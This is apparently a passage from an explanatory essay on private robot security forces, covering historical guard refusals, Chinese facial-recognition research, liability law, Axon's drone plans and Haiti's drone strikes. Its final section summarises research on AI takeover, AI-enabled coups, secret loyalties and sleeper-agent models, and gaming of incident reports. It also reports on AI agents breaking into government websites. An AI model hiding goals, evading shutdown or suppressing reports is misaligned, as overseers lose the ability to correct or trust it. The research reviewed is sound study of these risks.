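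But many soldiers did not refuse. The Company's Madras army stayed almost entirely loyal, and Sikh and Gurkha soldiers helped the British retake Delhi that September. The Company's side won the war with many reinforcements from Britain, but Parliament transferred the Company's territories and armies to the Crown in 1858. The people in those territories remained under British rule. Parliament had been cutting back the Company's powers for decades and had ended its trading business in 1833, so the rebellion finished something that politicians had started.

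The Pinkerton agency supplied guards and strikebreakers to American companies. In 1892 the Carnegie Steel Company locked out its workers at Homestead, Pennsylvania, in a dispute over wages. It faced roughly the choice in the example, between a concession and force, and in July it brought in about 300 Pinkerton men by river barge to take back the mill. Armed workers met the barges, and the fighting lasted most of the day and killed about ten people. The agency had hired many of its men just for this job, without telling them where they were going. Some refused to keep fighting, and experienced agents struggled to stop the recruits from swimming away. The whole party surrendered that afternoon.

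Carnegie Steel still won. The governor sent about 8,500 state militiamen, who did obey orders, and the mill reopened under their protection with replacement workers. After a public outcry, Congress barred the federal government from hiring Pinkerton employees in 1893, and a number of states restricted the use of armed guards from elsewhere. But the agency survived, and in 1999 it was bought by Securitas, the guard company that now rents Asylon's robots.

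Pennsylvania's Coal and Iron Police are the least encouraging case. Laws of 1865 and 1866 let railways, mines and mills choose and pay their own police officers, and the state gave these officers full police powers. For more than sixty years they mostly did what their employers wanted, including evicting strikers' families from company houses and beating union organisers. In February 1929 company officers beat a miner named John Barcoski to death. The killing turned the public against the system, and Governor Gifford Pinchot ended it in 1931 by revoking the officers' commissions.

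| Force | What the guards did | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| East India Company's armies | Obeyed for a century, then many rebelled in 1857 | Parliament took over in 1858 |
| Pinkertons at Homestead | Fought, then some refused and all surrendered | Laws of the 1890s restricted such forces |
| Coal and Iron Police | Mostly obeyed | The governor withdrew their powers in 1931 |

These three famous cases are not a fair sample, but the guards' refusal was decisive in only one of them. Guards tended to refuse when the owners offended them, as in India, or put them in more danger than they had agreed to, as at Homestead. Sympathy for the people on the other side seems to have mattered less than La Boétie might have hoped, and there is hardly any sign of it in Pennsylvania.

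In each case a government was able to step in from outside because it had its own armed men. With robots in place of soldiers, there would have been no rebellion in India. Robots would have changed much less in Pennsylvania, where the human officers already behaved as the companies wished. A governor could revoke the powers of a robot force just as Pinchot did, as long as the state police did not rent their robots from the same company.

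### Facial recognition in China

No government or company has yet replaced its guards with robots, so nobody can measure what that does to protest. Facial recognition takes over a smaller part of the work, identifying who was at a protest. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied its use by Chinese police. They matched 9,267 reported episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchases from a database of almost three million contracts. The database included 28,023 public security contracts with facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

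Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. A booming city might have both more protests and more contracts without one causing the other. So Beraja and colleagues repeated the calculation using only the unrest they could predict from local weather on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. A storm can affect whether people gather but gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. The estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

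Testing whether the software reduced unrest was harder, because places with more unrest buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore checked whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police already had more AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras without AI made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks. The last result makes it less likely that well-run cities simply had both more technology and fewer protests. The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, with a margin of error from almost no effect to about a half.

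A year after buying the software, police departments were hiring fewer new officers, and a larger share of those they did hire worked at desks. This finding bears most directly on refusal, because an officer at a desk never has to look at a crowd and decide whether to hit someone. The police may even prevent a crowd from forming if they can identify organisers in advance and visit them at home.

The sellers also benefited. Within two years of a first contract with police in an area of recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent, and was about three times as likely to start exporting. Many of the new products were for commercial customers, so in this case helping a government control its people also made companies better at their ordinary business.

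Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Only about a quarter of the events they count as unrest were protests, and the count also includes demands and threats. In China the state gives the orders, while the companies are suppliers who know that the government punishes businessmen who annoy it.

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, dispute the common assumption that the technology neatly favours rulers. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out that frightened people hide what they think, so a system that learns from their evasive and censored behaviour makes false predictions. This is a good objection to software that tries to predict who will become a dissident. It is weaker against software that only has to recognise faces, because people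 can hide their opinions more easily than their faces.

### The people robots would still need

Robots need technicians, electricity, spare parts and often remote operators, so some people could still refuse to help run them. *Autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, argues that the operators could be far fewer than the guards they replace. A ruler could monitor them through digital records and put them in a few buildings, where a handful of armed loyalists could manage them. The post adds that robots might rely more on nonlethal force, because no officer's life is at stake, which would give a protest movement fewer martyrs.

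A small staff is easier to watch and to pay well, but each member may have more power. Suppose any one of a fleet's fifty technicians can disable it, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is about 39 per cent, nearly twice the risk with the human guards in the example. If disabling the fleet takes ten technicians acting together, the chance is practically zero. A ruler who understood this would insist on a system that no single technician could stop, and engineers would recommend a similar design for safety reasons.

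Civilians' refusal to cooperate has sometimes been enough to defeat a coup. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as head of the German government. The rebel soldiers followed their orders, and most of the army declined to fight them. But civil servants refused to work for Kapp, and a general strike shut off much of the city's power, gas and water. He gave up after four days. Today's robots, which run for an hour or two on a battery, would be very vulnerable to such a strike unless their owner had private generators. Carvalho would answer that AI will eventually run the power stations and ministries too. Until it does, replacing the guards removes only one of the groups that can refuse to cooperate.

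### Rivals, hackers and crowds

Owners also compete with one another. In the past, competition between powerful factions sometimes helped ordinary people, because a losing faction could give them the vote in return for their support as voters, fighters and taxpayers. A faction that can buy another thousand robots has less reason to offer this bargain. Competition between robot owners might still stop any one of them from taking over, much as rival states restrain each other, but people living between two armed owners might not feel much safer. They would be better off if one of the rivals were an elected government with its own force.

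A robot fleet can also fail all at once. Ten thousand guards have ten thousand minds, while ten thousand robots may run the same software with the same flaw. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid, that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control. An infected robot could then infect others nearby. In the example, robots that cost 5 remain the cheaper choice until their chance of failure reaches 18.75 per cent, so hacking would have to be a serious and continuing danger to change the elite's mind. It might also raise the stakes, since guards who go home leave the palace undefended, but hacked robots could attack it. At a 2 per cent chance of failure, though, the loss would have to reach 750 rather than 80 before the elite preferred to concede. (Hackers are not accountable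 to the public either. A criminal gang or a foreign state could take over the fleet and use it for something worse.)

Crowds can make trouble for machines too. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argued that commercial AI succeeds because businesses give it orderly conditions, and that the uncertainty of conflict has frustrated ambitious attempts at military automation since the Cold War. AI has improved so much since 2023 that this record is now a poor guide to what the software can do. But the conditions still differ. Shoppers in a car park rarely try to confuse a patrol robot, while protesters would arrive with paint, nets and ropes, and learn within days what worked.

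### How often do guards refuse?

The strongest objection to this argument is that human guards usually obey orders. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general who commanded the Chinese army's 38th Group Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. A court martial sentenced him to five years in prison. Other officers took his troops into the city, and the army killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. If commanders can replace anyone who refuses, robots remove a protection that was already weak.

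This reply is partly right, and the history of the Coal and Iron Police supports it. But counting obeyed orders exaggerates how obedient guards are. Rulers try not to give orders they expect their guards to refuse, so history books record massacres that soldiers carried out and unexpected mutinies, but very few of the orders that ministers considered and dropped. In the example, the elite never sends the guards, even though they would obey 80 per cent of the time. A historian of that country would find no refusals and might conclude that its guards restrained nobody.

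Private guards can refuse orders at less personal risk than soldiers, which helps the public. A soldier who refuses can go to prison, while a private guard can quit and lose a few weeks' pay. But the employer can hire somebody else the next morning, so one guard's refusal seldom changes much unless the order is so bad that replacements are hard to find. A company with robots would not have to look for replacements unless the developers had trained the robots to refuse unlawful orders and the owner could not undo that training.

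## Who answers for the harm a private security robot does?

Courts can punish a human guard who carries out an unlawful order, and fear of punishment is one reason guards refuse such orders. A robot has no such fear, so any deterrent has to work on the people and companies behind it, and there may be several for a single robot.

Suppose a shopping centre in the United States has robots in its car park that can block a person's way. One evening a robot misreads the number plate of a visitor, Joan Petrie, and matches it to a car on the centre's list of suspected shoplifters. The robot rolls in front of her and tells her to wait. A remote operator, who is watching thirty robots from another city, sees the words "confirmed match" and presses "hold". When Petrie tries to walk around the robot, it moves to block her, and she trips over its base and breaks her wrist.

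The centre's owner hired a guard company, which employs the operator and leases the robot from a supplier. The supplier licensed software from an AI developer to read number plates and steer the robot. Petrie has no contract with any of them, except perhaps through the terms printed on her parking ticket.

### Whom could she sue?

Petrie's claim would fall under tort law, which lets injured people seek compensation and varies by state. Her lawyer would probably start with the property owner, which has insurance and is easy to find. An owner who invites customers in must take reasonable care to keep them safe. Petrie would have to show that the owner knew or should have known about the danger, for example because other visitors had complained that the robots bumped into them. The owner might reply that it left security to a specialist contractor, but some courts don't let owners pass on this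 duty.

The guard company is liable for its employees' carelessness at work. Petrie could argue that the operator pressed "hold" without checking the number plate, or that the company gave one person too many robots to watch. If each robot raises an alert every ten minutes, the operator has twenty seconds for each one.

She could also sue the guard company for false imprisonment, which means deliberately confining someone without legal authority. She would have to show that she had no reasonable way past the robot. Most states let a shop hold someone for a reasonable time if it has reasonable grounds to suspect theft, so the case could depend on whether a computer match that no one checked counts as reasonable grounds.

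If the robot had stopped Petrie without the operator's involvement, the guard company might say that nobody had meant to confine her. A 1971 ruling makes that defence look weak. Iowa's supreme court upheld damages of $30,000 against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to fire at anyone who opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. It wounded a man who had come to steal old bottles and jars. The couple weren't there, but the court held that people may not use a device to do what they could not lawfully do in person.

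The robot supplier faces product liability. In many states, a company that leases out a defective product has to pay for the injuries the product causes, even if the company was careful. But Petrie would need expert witnesses to prove the defect, and often also to prove that a safer design was practical, such as a robot that freezes whenever someone comes within half a metre.

Petrie would have a harder case against the AI developer, and would have to show that its software was defective in itself or that the developer had helped build it into the robot. The developer could reply that it sold a general tool and that the supplier chose to use it for stopping people. It might also argue that software is not a "product", though this defence may be weakening. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim over the Character.AI chatbot go ahead.

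The operator is personally liable for carelessness but probably has little money. The operator's greater risk is taking the blame for everyone else. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber criminally, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

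Petrie's own evidence consists of her medical records, any photographs she took and any witnesses she can find. The rest belongs to the companies.

| Who holds it | Evidence | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Property owner | Complaints and earlier incident reports | The owner knew about the danger |
| Guard company | Operator's screen records and staff rota | Nobody checked the match |
| Robot supplier | Video, sensor data and reports from other sites | How the robot moved, and whether this had happened before |
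| AI developer | Test results and error rates | Misreadings were foreseeable |

Once Petrie sues, a court can order the companies to hand this over. But if the robot deletes its recordings after two weeks, as some police departments' K5 robots do, her lawyer has to demand them almost immediately.

The cost of proving a defect may keep her claim against the supplier out of court. If her injury is worth $40,000 and robotics experts charge $50,000 to find the defect, no sensible lawyer will pursue the supplier. She would probably settle with the property owner's insurer, perhaps on condition that she keep quiet, and other visitors would learn nothing about the robot.

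Market power makes this worse, because damages that could deter a small supplier could be a routine expense for a dominant one. At the invented prices used earlier, a sole licensor earns $175,200 a year above cost on each guard post. It could pay a $40,000 settlement at every post every year and still keep $135,200 per post. A supplier with competitors earns $8,760 a year above cost on each post, so one such settlement would wipe out more than four years' earnings from that post.

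### The child at Stanford Shopping Center

In July 2016 a Knightscope K5 security robot collided with 16-month-old Harwin Cheng at Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. According to his mother's account in Gizmodo, he bumped into the robot and fell, and it kept going and ran over his foot. Fortune (2016) reported that his foot swelled but was not broken.

Knightscope apologised for what it called a "freakish accident" but gave a different account. According to KTVU's *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*, the company said the robot's own video showed it veering away and stopping before the boy ran into it and fell. The central question is whether the robot moved after he fell, and the company held the best evidence. The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) describes the company's own report on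 the collision. The K5 had nearly 30 sensors and laser devices, so the company had a lot of data to choose from.

The mother also said a security guard had told her that the same robot had hurt another child a few days earlier. If true, this would have been strong evidence that the companies knew of a danger. But the public heard the claim third-hand, and only the people who kept the incident log could easily check it.

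The Stanford injury is legally simpler than Petrie's. Nobody had flagged the boy or wanted to stop him, so the only question was whether the robot was safe around small children, not whether he had been falsely imprisoned. In *Accountability for the Actions of Robots*, Calo, Chizeck and colleagues mention the yellow lines that keep people away from industrial robots in factories. A shopping centre has no such lines, and a company that puts a heavy robot there should expect toddlers to run into it.

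The shopping centre took its robots out of service within days and began its own investigation. As the customer, it could do this without proving that anyone was at fault.

### Rules for police that don't cover shopping centres

If a police robot had stopped Petrie, she could have sued over an unreasonable seizure, which the US Constitution forbids. But under the state action doctrine, constitutional limits apply to a private company only when its conduct counts as the government's own.

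The Constitution can apply to private guards when a state gives them police powers. In 2001, guards at a Detroit casino detained Stella Romanski, aged 72, after she picked up a five-cent token left in a slot machine. A federal appeals court held that the Constitution applied because Michigan law had given the guard who detained her the power to make arrests. A government permit alone is usually not enough. A guard company can therefore avoid constitutional limits if it never seeks police powers for its robots and relies on a shop's ordinary right to hold suspected thieves.

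Petrie might still find it easier to get money from a shopping centre than from a city. Police officers can often defeat a civil rights claim by pleading qualified immunity, which protects them unless they broke clearly established law, but a private guard company facing an ordinary negligence claim has no such defence. The larger loss is in oversight, because the US Justice Department can sue a police department over a pattern of unconstitutional stops but cannot use that power against an ordinary private guard company.

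Even the rules on police use of force assume a human officer. American courts ask what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, and allow for fear and split-second decisions. In *Policing Police Robots* (2016), the law professor Elizabeth Joh points out that a robot feels neither fear nor anger, so it may deserve less leeway. She adds that if robots are merely property, they should not be allowed to defend themselves against people. By the same reasoning, if Petrie had kicked the robot to get away, the guard company could not claim that the robot had acted in self-defense.

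Licensing rules are also written for human guards. California requires a guard to pass a criminal background check and take 40 hours of training, which covers powers of arrest and the use of force. Britain's 2001 licensing law refers to "manned guarding". These requirements have no obvious equivalent for the software that controls when a robot blocks someone's path. A regulator can take away a violent guard's licence, and it may be able to suspend the guard company's too. But the supplier and the AI developer may not need a guard licence, even though a fault in their software could affect every site that uses it.

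The public can also learn more about police robots than private ones. The news site MuckRock used a public records request to find out what a K5 leased by police in Huntington Park, California, could record. MuckRock's *Is the new officer policing your local beat actually a robot?* reports that the city leased the robot without competitive bids, on the grounds that Knightscope was the only supplier. Petrie cannot make a public records request to a shopping centre.

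Suppliers can also limit what the police reveal. *The Undue Influence of Surveillance Technology Companies on Policing* (Joh, 2017) describes the secrecy around Stingrays, devices that imitate a mobile phone tower to identify nearby phones. Their maker, the Harris Corporation, told regulators that it needed confidentiality to protect its designs from competitors and to stop criminals from evading the devices. Police departments had to sign secrecy agreements to use them. In 2011 Baltimore's police agreed that, if the FBI asked, they would seek the dismissal of a criminal case rather than disclose information about the technology.

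A robot supplier could make the same two arguments about its software. A judge in Petrie's case might let her lawyer see the error rates but order the lawyer not to publish them. Seeing them could be enough for her to win, but the next visitor still wouldn't know how often the software makes mistakes.

### If the car park were in Rotterdam

Petrie would have a better chance against the supplier in the European Union. Manufacturers there have had to pay for injuries from defective products since the 1980s, whether or not they were careless, but lawyers disagreed about whether this applied to software. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and makes the maker of a defective component liable as well, so Petrie could claim directly from the AI developer. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed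 on the market after that date.

A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that its own later updates cause. This matters for robots whose software the supplier can change remotely.

The directive also lets a court order the supplier to disclose what it knows once Petrie has shown that her claim is plausible. If the supplier refuses, the court will presume that the robot was defective. The court can also presume a defect if she shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The supplier can try to rebut either presumption. Separately, EU data protection law entitles her to ask for a copy of the video of herself, which she should normally receive within a month, but she would need to ask before the robot deletes it.

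The directive covers the injury to her wrist and any medically recognised psychological harm, but not the humiliation of a wrongful stop. It does not apply to the property owner or the guard company if they only use the robot, so she would have to sue them under national law. Robots already on the market mostly stay under the old rules, so two identical robots in the same car park could fall under different laws for years.

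The EU's AI Act covers the prevention of harm, not compensation for it. It banned certain practices from February 2025 and imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models from that August. Its main rules for high-risk systems, including human oversight and record-keeping, were due to apply from August 2026. EU lawmakers have agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws.

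It is unclear whether Petrie's robot would count as high-risk. It would if it identified her face from a distance, but reading a number plate is not biometric identification. It might still qualify if its AI performed a safety function, such as avoiding collisions. The Act also bans most live facial recognition in public places for law enforcement, but the ban applies only to the police and those acting for them. A shopping centre that scans faces for its own purposes is not covered, although data protection law makes such scanning hard to justify.

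The European Commission proposed a separate law in 2022 to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. People must mostly rely on each country's ordinary law for anything the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover.

### Is anyone to blame?

Some philosophers think better laws would not solve the whole problem, because a robot could do harm for which nobody deserves blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. When a machine keeps learning, its makers become less able to do either. Suppose the robot had learned from months of recordings to move closer to people who walk quickly. No engineer wrote that rule, and the operator did not know about it. Matthias thought society would have to stop using such machines or accept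 that nobody would be responsible for some of the harm.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon kills civilians, it seems unfair to blame programmers who warned that it might make mistakes, or an officer who could not have predicted its choice of target. Punishing the weapon would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so using these weapons would be wrong.

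The usual reply is that people who deploy a machine can be responsible for taking the risk, even if they could not foresee the particular accident, just as the Iowa couple did not know whom their shotgun would hit. Knightscope's chief executive has said that its robots can read 300 licence plates a minute, according to Bigda's *Unauthorized Use of Force and Robotic Security Guards*. Suppose 5,000 cars visit Petrie's shopping centre each day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000. Nobody could have predicted that it would flag her, but a manager could have calculated that there would be about 180 false alerts a year. A manager who knew this and still told the robots to block people's way accepted a large number of wrongful stops.

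This reply is convincing for common errors but weaker for behaviour nobody has seen before. Even then, a supplier may be to blame if it lets its robots change their behaviour without testing the changes. A robot could still hurt someone when everyone took reasonable care, but people accept the same risk from cars and lifts.

In Petrie's case, people made every important decision. Someone chose to put suspected shoplifters' cars on a list, someone decided that one operator could watch thirty robots, and someone designed a screen that displayed "confirmed match" when nobody had confirmed anything. Those people may work for four companies, each of which can blame another. That would make it hard to find out who was at fault, but it does not mean that nobody was.

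Moral blame is also different from compensation. New Zealand has a public scheme that pays for accidental injuries regardless of fault and mostly bars injured people from suing for damages. The scheme would pay for Petrie's treatment even if the responsibility gap were real. Conversely, the guard company could dismiss the operator and still pay Petrie nothing.

Blame and compensation don't necessarily stop the practice. In 1976 police in Los Angeles stopped Adolph Lyons over a broken tail light and choked him until he passed out. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that he could sue for damages but could not get a court order against such chokeholds, because he could not show that the police were likely to choke him again. Petrie would face a similar obstacle in federal court if she asked a judge to stop the robots from blocking people. Her best hope might be that the shopping centre ends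 the practice to avoid paying more compensation.

### Axon's ethics board

A company can invite outsiders to question its plans without giving them the power to block those plans. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of 12 academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers. The board spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser, according to The Markup (2023). In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a small trial in which police would use the drone only when it might keep them from firing a gun.

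On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a far larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, alongside cameras monitored by AI. Fortune (2022) reported that the drone could ram an attacker if the Taser failed to stop him. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, argued that the drone might save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate on school safety.

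Nine board members resigned four days later. In their letter, the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they said that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them. They objected to constant surveillance, which they expected to harm communities of colour in particular, and thought the drone had "no realistic chance" of solving the problem of mass shootings. Tasers can also cause harm. Joh (2016) counts at least 48 people who died in 2015 in incidents where police used one.

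MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that Axon halted the plan at about the same time. According to the letter, the board had earlier influenced Axon's decisions to leave facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media.

So the board had influence, but Axon was free to ignore its advice. The resignations attracted far more attention than the 8–4 vote had, but the nine members who resigned could do so only once, and afterwards they could no longer see what the company was planning. In 2023 Axon bought a maker of military drones. It now competes with the surveillance company Flock to provide what ACLU's *Surveillance Profits and the Police* (2026) calls an "operating system for police departments", and both companies sell drones. If Axon wins, police departments that object to its next weapon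 may find it hard to switch suppliers.

### Armed drones in Haiti

In Haiti, a private company is already involved in killing people with drones. Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé created a task force in March 2025 to attack the gangs that control much of the capital, Port-au-Prince, according to a report to the UN Security Council (2025). The task force consists of police officers, soldiers and foreign contractors, including Vectus Global, which is run by Erik Prince, the founder of the military contractor Blackwater. IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that Vectus sent nearly 200 people under a one-year contract.

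The drones have very little autonomy because a person steers them. Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026) describes a pilot who wears a headset and sees through the drone's camera until it explodes. The UN report calls the drones loitering munitions, a term that also covers weapons that can choose their own targets.

Human Rights Watch counted at least 1,243 deaths in about 140 strikes between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Reuters (2026), the dead included 43 adult civilians and 17 children, or about 5 per cent of the total. The deadliest strike killed 57 people.

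In Haiti, 523 people died in drone operations from January to March 2026. This figure comes from subtracting deaths in ground operations from the total for all security operations in the *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026), published by BINUH, the UN's office in Haiti. Of the dead, 41 (about 8 per cent) were residents with no gang ties, and the drones injured another 28 such residents. On 11 March a drone fell into the yard of a house and badly injured two girls, aged seven and nine, one of whom lost a foot. From April to June, drones killed or injured nine people without gang ties, six of them children, according to BINUH's *Haiti* (2026).

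The civilian share of the deaths depends on whom investigators count as gang members, and membership is hard to establish in a crowded neighbourhood under gang control. Victims' relatives and gang members told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians. The gangs have reason to exaggerate, but officials have published little that would confirm or refute the claim.

The chain of command is also unclear. JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* cites reports that the prime minister controls the task force, but says the international community has received no information about its mandate or membership. The task force operates outside the normal oversight of the national police. Reuters attributes the strikes to Haitian forces supported by Vectus, while BINUH attributes them to a foreign company. A prosecutor would need to know which account is right,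 because a contractor who chooses a target and fires is in a different legal position from one who trains a Haitian pilot.

The drones have helped against the gangs, which kill, rape and kidnap on a large scale. The *Interim report of the Panel of Experts on Haiti* (2026), by a UN panel that monitors sanctions, found that the strikes had frightened gang members and helped slow their advance. A clergyman told Il Post that drones had helped the police take a strategic checkpoint near Kenscoff, outside the capital, where gangs had killed 164 civilians in July and August. But the need for force does not explain why the strikes have received so little scrutiny. In October 2025 the UN's human rights chief called them disproportionate and probably unlawful.

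In its report on the first quarter of 2026, BINUH said it had received no information that the authorities had opened any investigation into deaths and injuries from these operations. A decree of December 2025 made prosecuting senior officials even harder. Only a special High Court may now try them for crimes committed in office, and its procedure requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Haiti had no sitting Senate when its leaders adopted the decree. Most people the UN panel interviewed suspected the decree was meant to protect officials accused of corruption, but its wording would also cover a minister who ordered an unlawful drone strike.

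A pilot guided each drone, someone chose the target, and a government hired the company, so none of this is a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. An investigator with access to the video, the contract and the flight records could probably find out who did what.

An investigation into Prince's previous company, Blackwater, got much further. In 2007 its guards killed 17 Iraqis in a Baghdad square. FBI agents went to the scene, and in 2014 an American jury convicted four of the guards. President Trump pardoned all four in 2020.

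## How does corporate control compare with an AI takeover or a coup?

People steered the drones in Haiti, and people also give the orders in the robot scenario. Much of the research on AI catastrophes is instead about machines that stop following anyone's orders. Other researchers fear a sudden seizure of the state, or a slow change after which it hardly matters what people want. The same robots could be involved in all of these scenarios, but the causes differ, so a measure that prevents one may not prevent another, or may even make it more likely.

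### Machines that stop obeying

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. It can arise because developers reward a system for results they can measure, which are rarely exactly the results they want. Suppose a company trains its fleet-control software to reduce reported incidents. The software could learn to prevent incidents or to prevent reports, and the company's figures might look equally good either way.

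That is a nuisance in a system that only schedules patrols, but it is more dangerous in one that can make long plans, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and machines, and very hard to reach after somebody switches the system off. A system that understood this might behave well until nobody could stop it. In an AI takeover, such systems then take control from everyone, including the company's owners.

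Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a machine could take over without being conscious or hating people. They add that a capable system won't necessarily seek power, since that depends on its goals and the limits around it. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that even a good argument that AI systems could gain enormous power doesn't settle whether they would use it to disempower people.

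Developers already lose track of their systems in smaller ways. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI agents got into websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission without the company noticing at first, and that OpenAI confirmed the break-ins in September 2026. Breaking into a government website still requires far less capability than defeating a government.

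### A leader who no longer needs supporters

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest account of how AI could make a coup easier. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for very capable AI, published it. The paper assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. It describes three things that would then make coups easier, even in established democracies.

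One is singular loyalty, where a leader replaces people who might refuse orders with AI systems that obey only that leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of their examples, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival power is threatening it. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first. When the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey it.

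Another danger is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve the law or its buyer but works for someone else. Davidson and his co-authors think the leaders of AI projects are the most likely source, because their systems help build the next generation of AI and could pass the loyalty on to it. As a demonstration, researchers have made "sleeper agent" models that hide their aims. Tests before delivery might not reveal such a loyalty, particularly if the developer understands the technology much better than the people checking it.

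The third is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could set millions of copies to work on strategy and weapons, and so prepare a coup without employing anyone who might report it. They could also use AI to hack the army's existing robots.

In one example very close to the robot scenario, a chief executive turns a large robot workforce into an army. Forethought quotes an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run today, which could fall below $1 with mass production. Running a hundred thousand robots all year would cost nearly $16 billion at today's price and less than $900 million at $1 an hour. If the robots also did useful work, their earnings would cover that cost. Governments pay close attention to anyone who recruits 100,000 armed men, but they might welcome 100,000 warehouse robots because they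 expect exports to grow.

The executive would still have to arm the robots and deal with the army. The executive might not have to defeat all of it, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out.

*Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper on AI in robots and other machines, suggests that people without capital might have to rent robots from those who have it, and that the resulting concentration of corporate power could eventually help someone stage a coup. But an owner whose robot-licensing business succeeds has less reason to attempt a coup than one whose business doesn't. If ministries and courts already depend on the company's machines, the owner holds a comfortable position legally, and a coup would put it at risk.

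### Losing influence without a seizure of power

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in 2025, describes a danger that involves neither a coup nor an AI rebellion. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that economies and governments need workers and customers, and a country that let its people starve would soon run out of both. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent.

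If machines do the work better, that need disappears and the deliberate methods weaken too. Competition keeps the process going, because a manager who checks every one of an AI system's decisions falls behind one who doesn't. Companies that have automated can spend their profits persuading politicians and the public to allow more automation.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder version, in which people stay well off but lose their share of economic power, from a harsher one in which they can't meet basic needs. As a made-up example of the milder version, suppose people start with all of an economy's income. Their income then grows by 2 per cent a year while the whole economy grows by 10 per cent, mostly through machines producing things for other machines. After thirty years people are about 80 per cent richer, but their share of the economy's income has fallen to about a tenth. Few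 of them would feel that anything terrible had happened. In the harsher version, machines outbid people for land and energy, and food becomes unaffordable even though the economy is booming.

This resembles Carvalho's account, except that the owners may lose their power as well. An owner has formal control but little real power if software picks the investments, chooses the suppliers and sets the patrol rules, and the owner would go bankrupt by overruling it.

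### Robot companies at war with governments

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone, grouped by who intended the killing: states, institutions, individuals, the AI itself or nobody. Its story about institutions is a violent version of the robot scenario.

In the story, private fleets of robots learn to mine, manufacture and build more robots without outside help. Governments feel threatened, but the political parties take opposite sides and pass no laws. Employees start to rely on their company for protection and become more loyal to it than to their country. Those who object resign, which leaves the company with the people most hostile to the government. So although the company still has human staff, no one can count on them to refuse a dangerous order.

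Then foreign spy drones enter one company's site. The company destroys them and, without permission, attacks drone facilities in the country that sent them. When its own government sends in the police, frightened executives launch a secret cyberattack. The government traces it and responds with military force. Robot companies elsewhere see this as a threat to themselves, and several civil wars begin. One company has secretly prepared a biological weapon and a vaccine for its own staff. It releases the weapon after the next government attack, and most humans die within months.

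Critch and Tsimerman present this scenario as a danger that can be prevented. It depends on a long run of bad decisions, and its timetable already looks too fast, since humanoid robots in the story can do almost any human job by 2027. But it raises a problem for the hope that rival private fleets would keep one another in check. Although nobody in the story wants to rule the world, the companies build up their forces for protection, and each side's precautions frighten the other.

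### The five scenarios side by side

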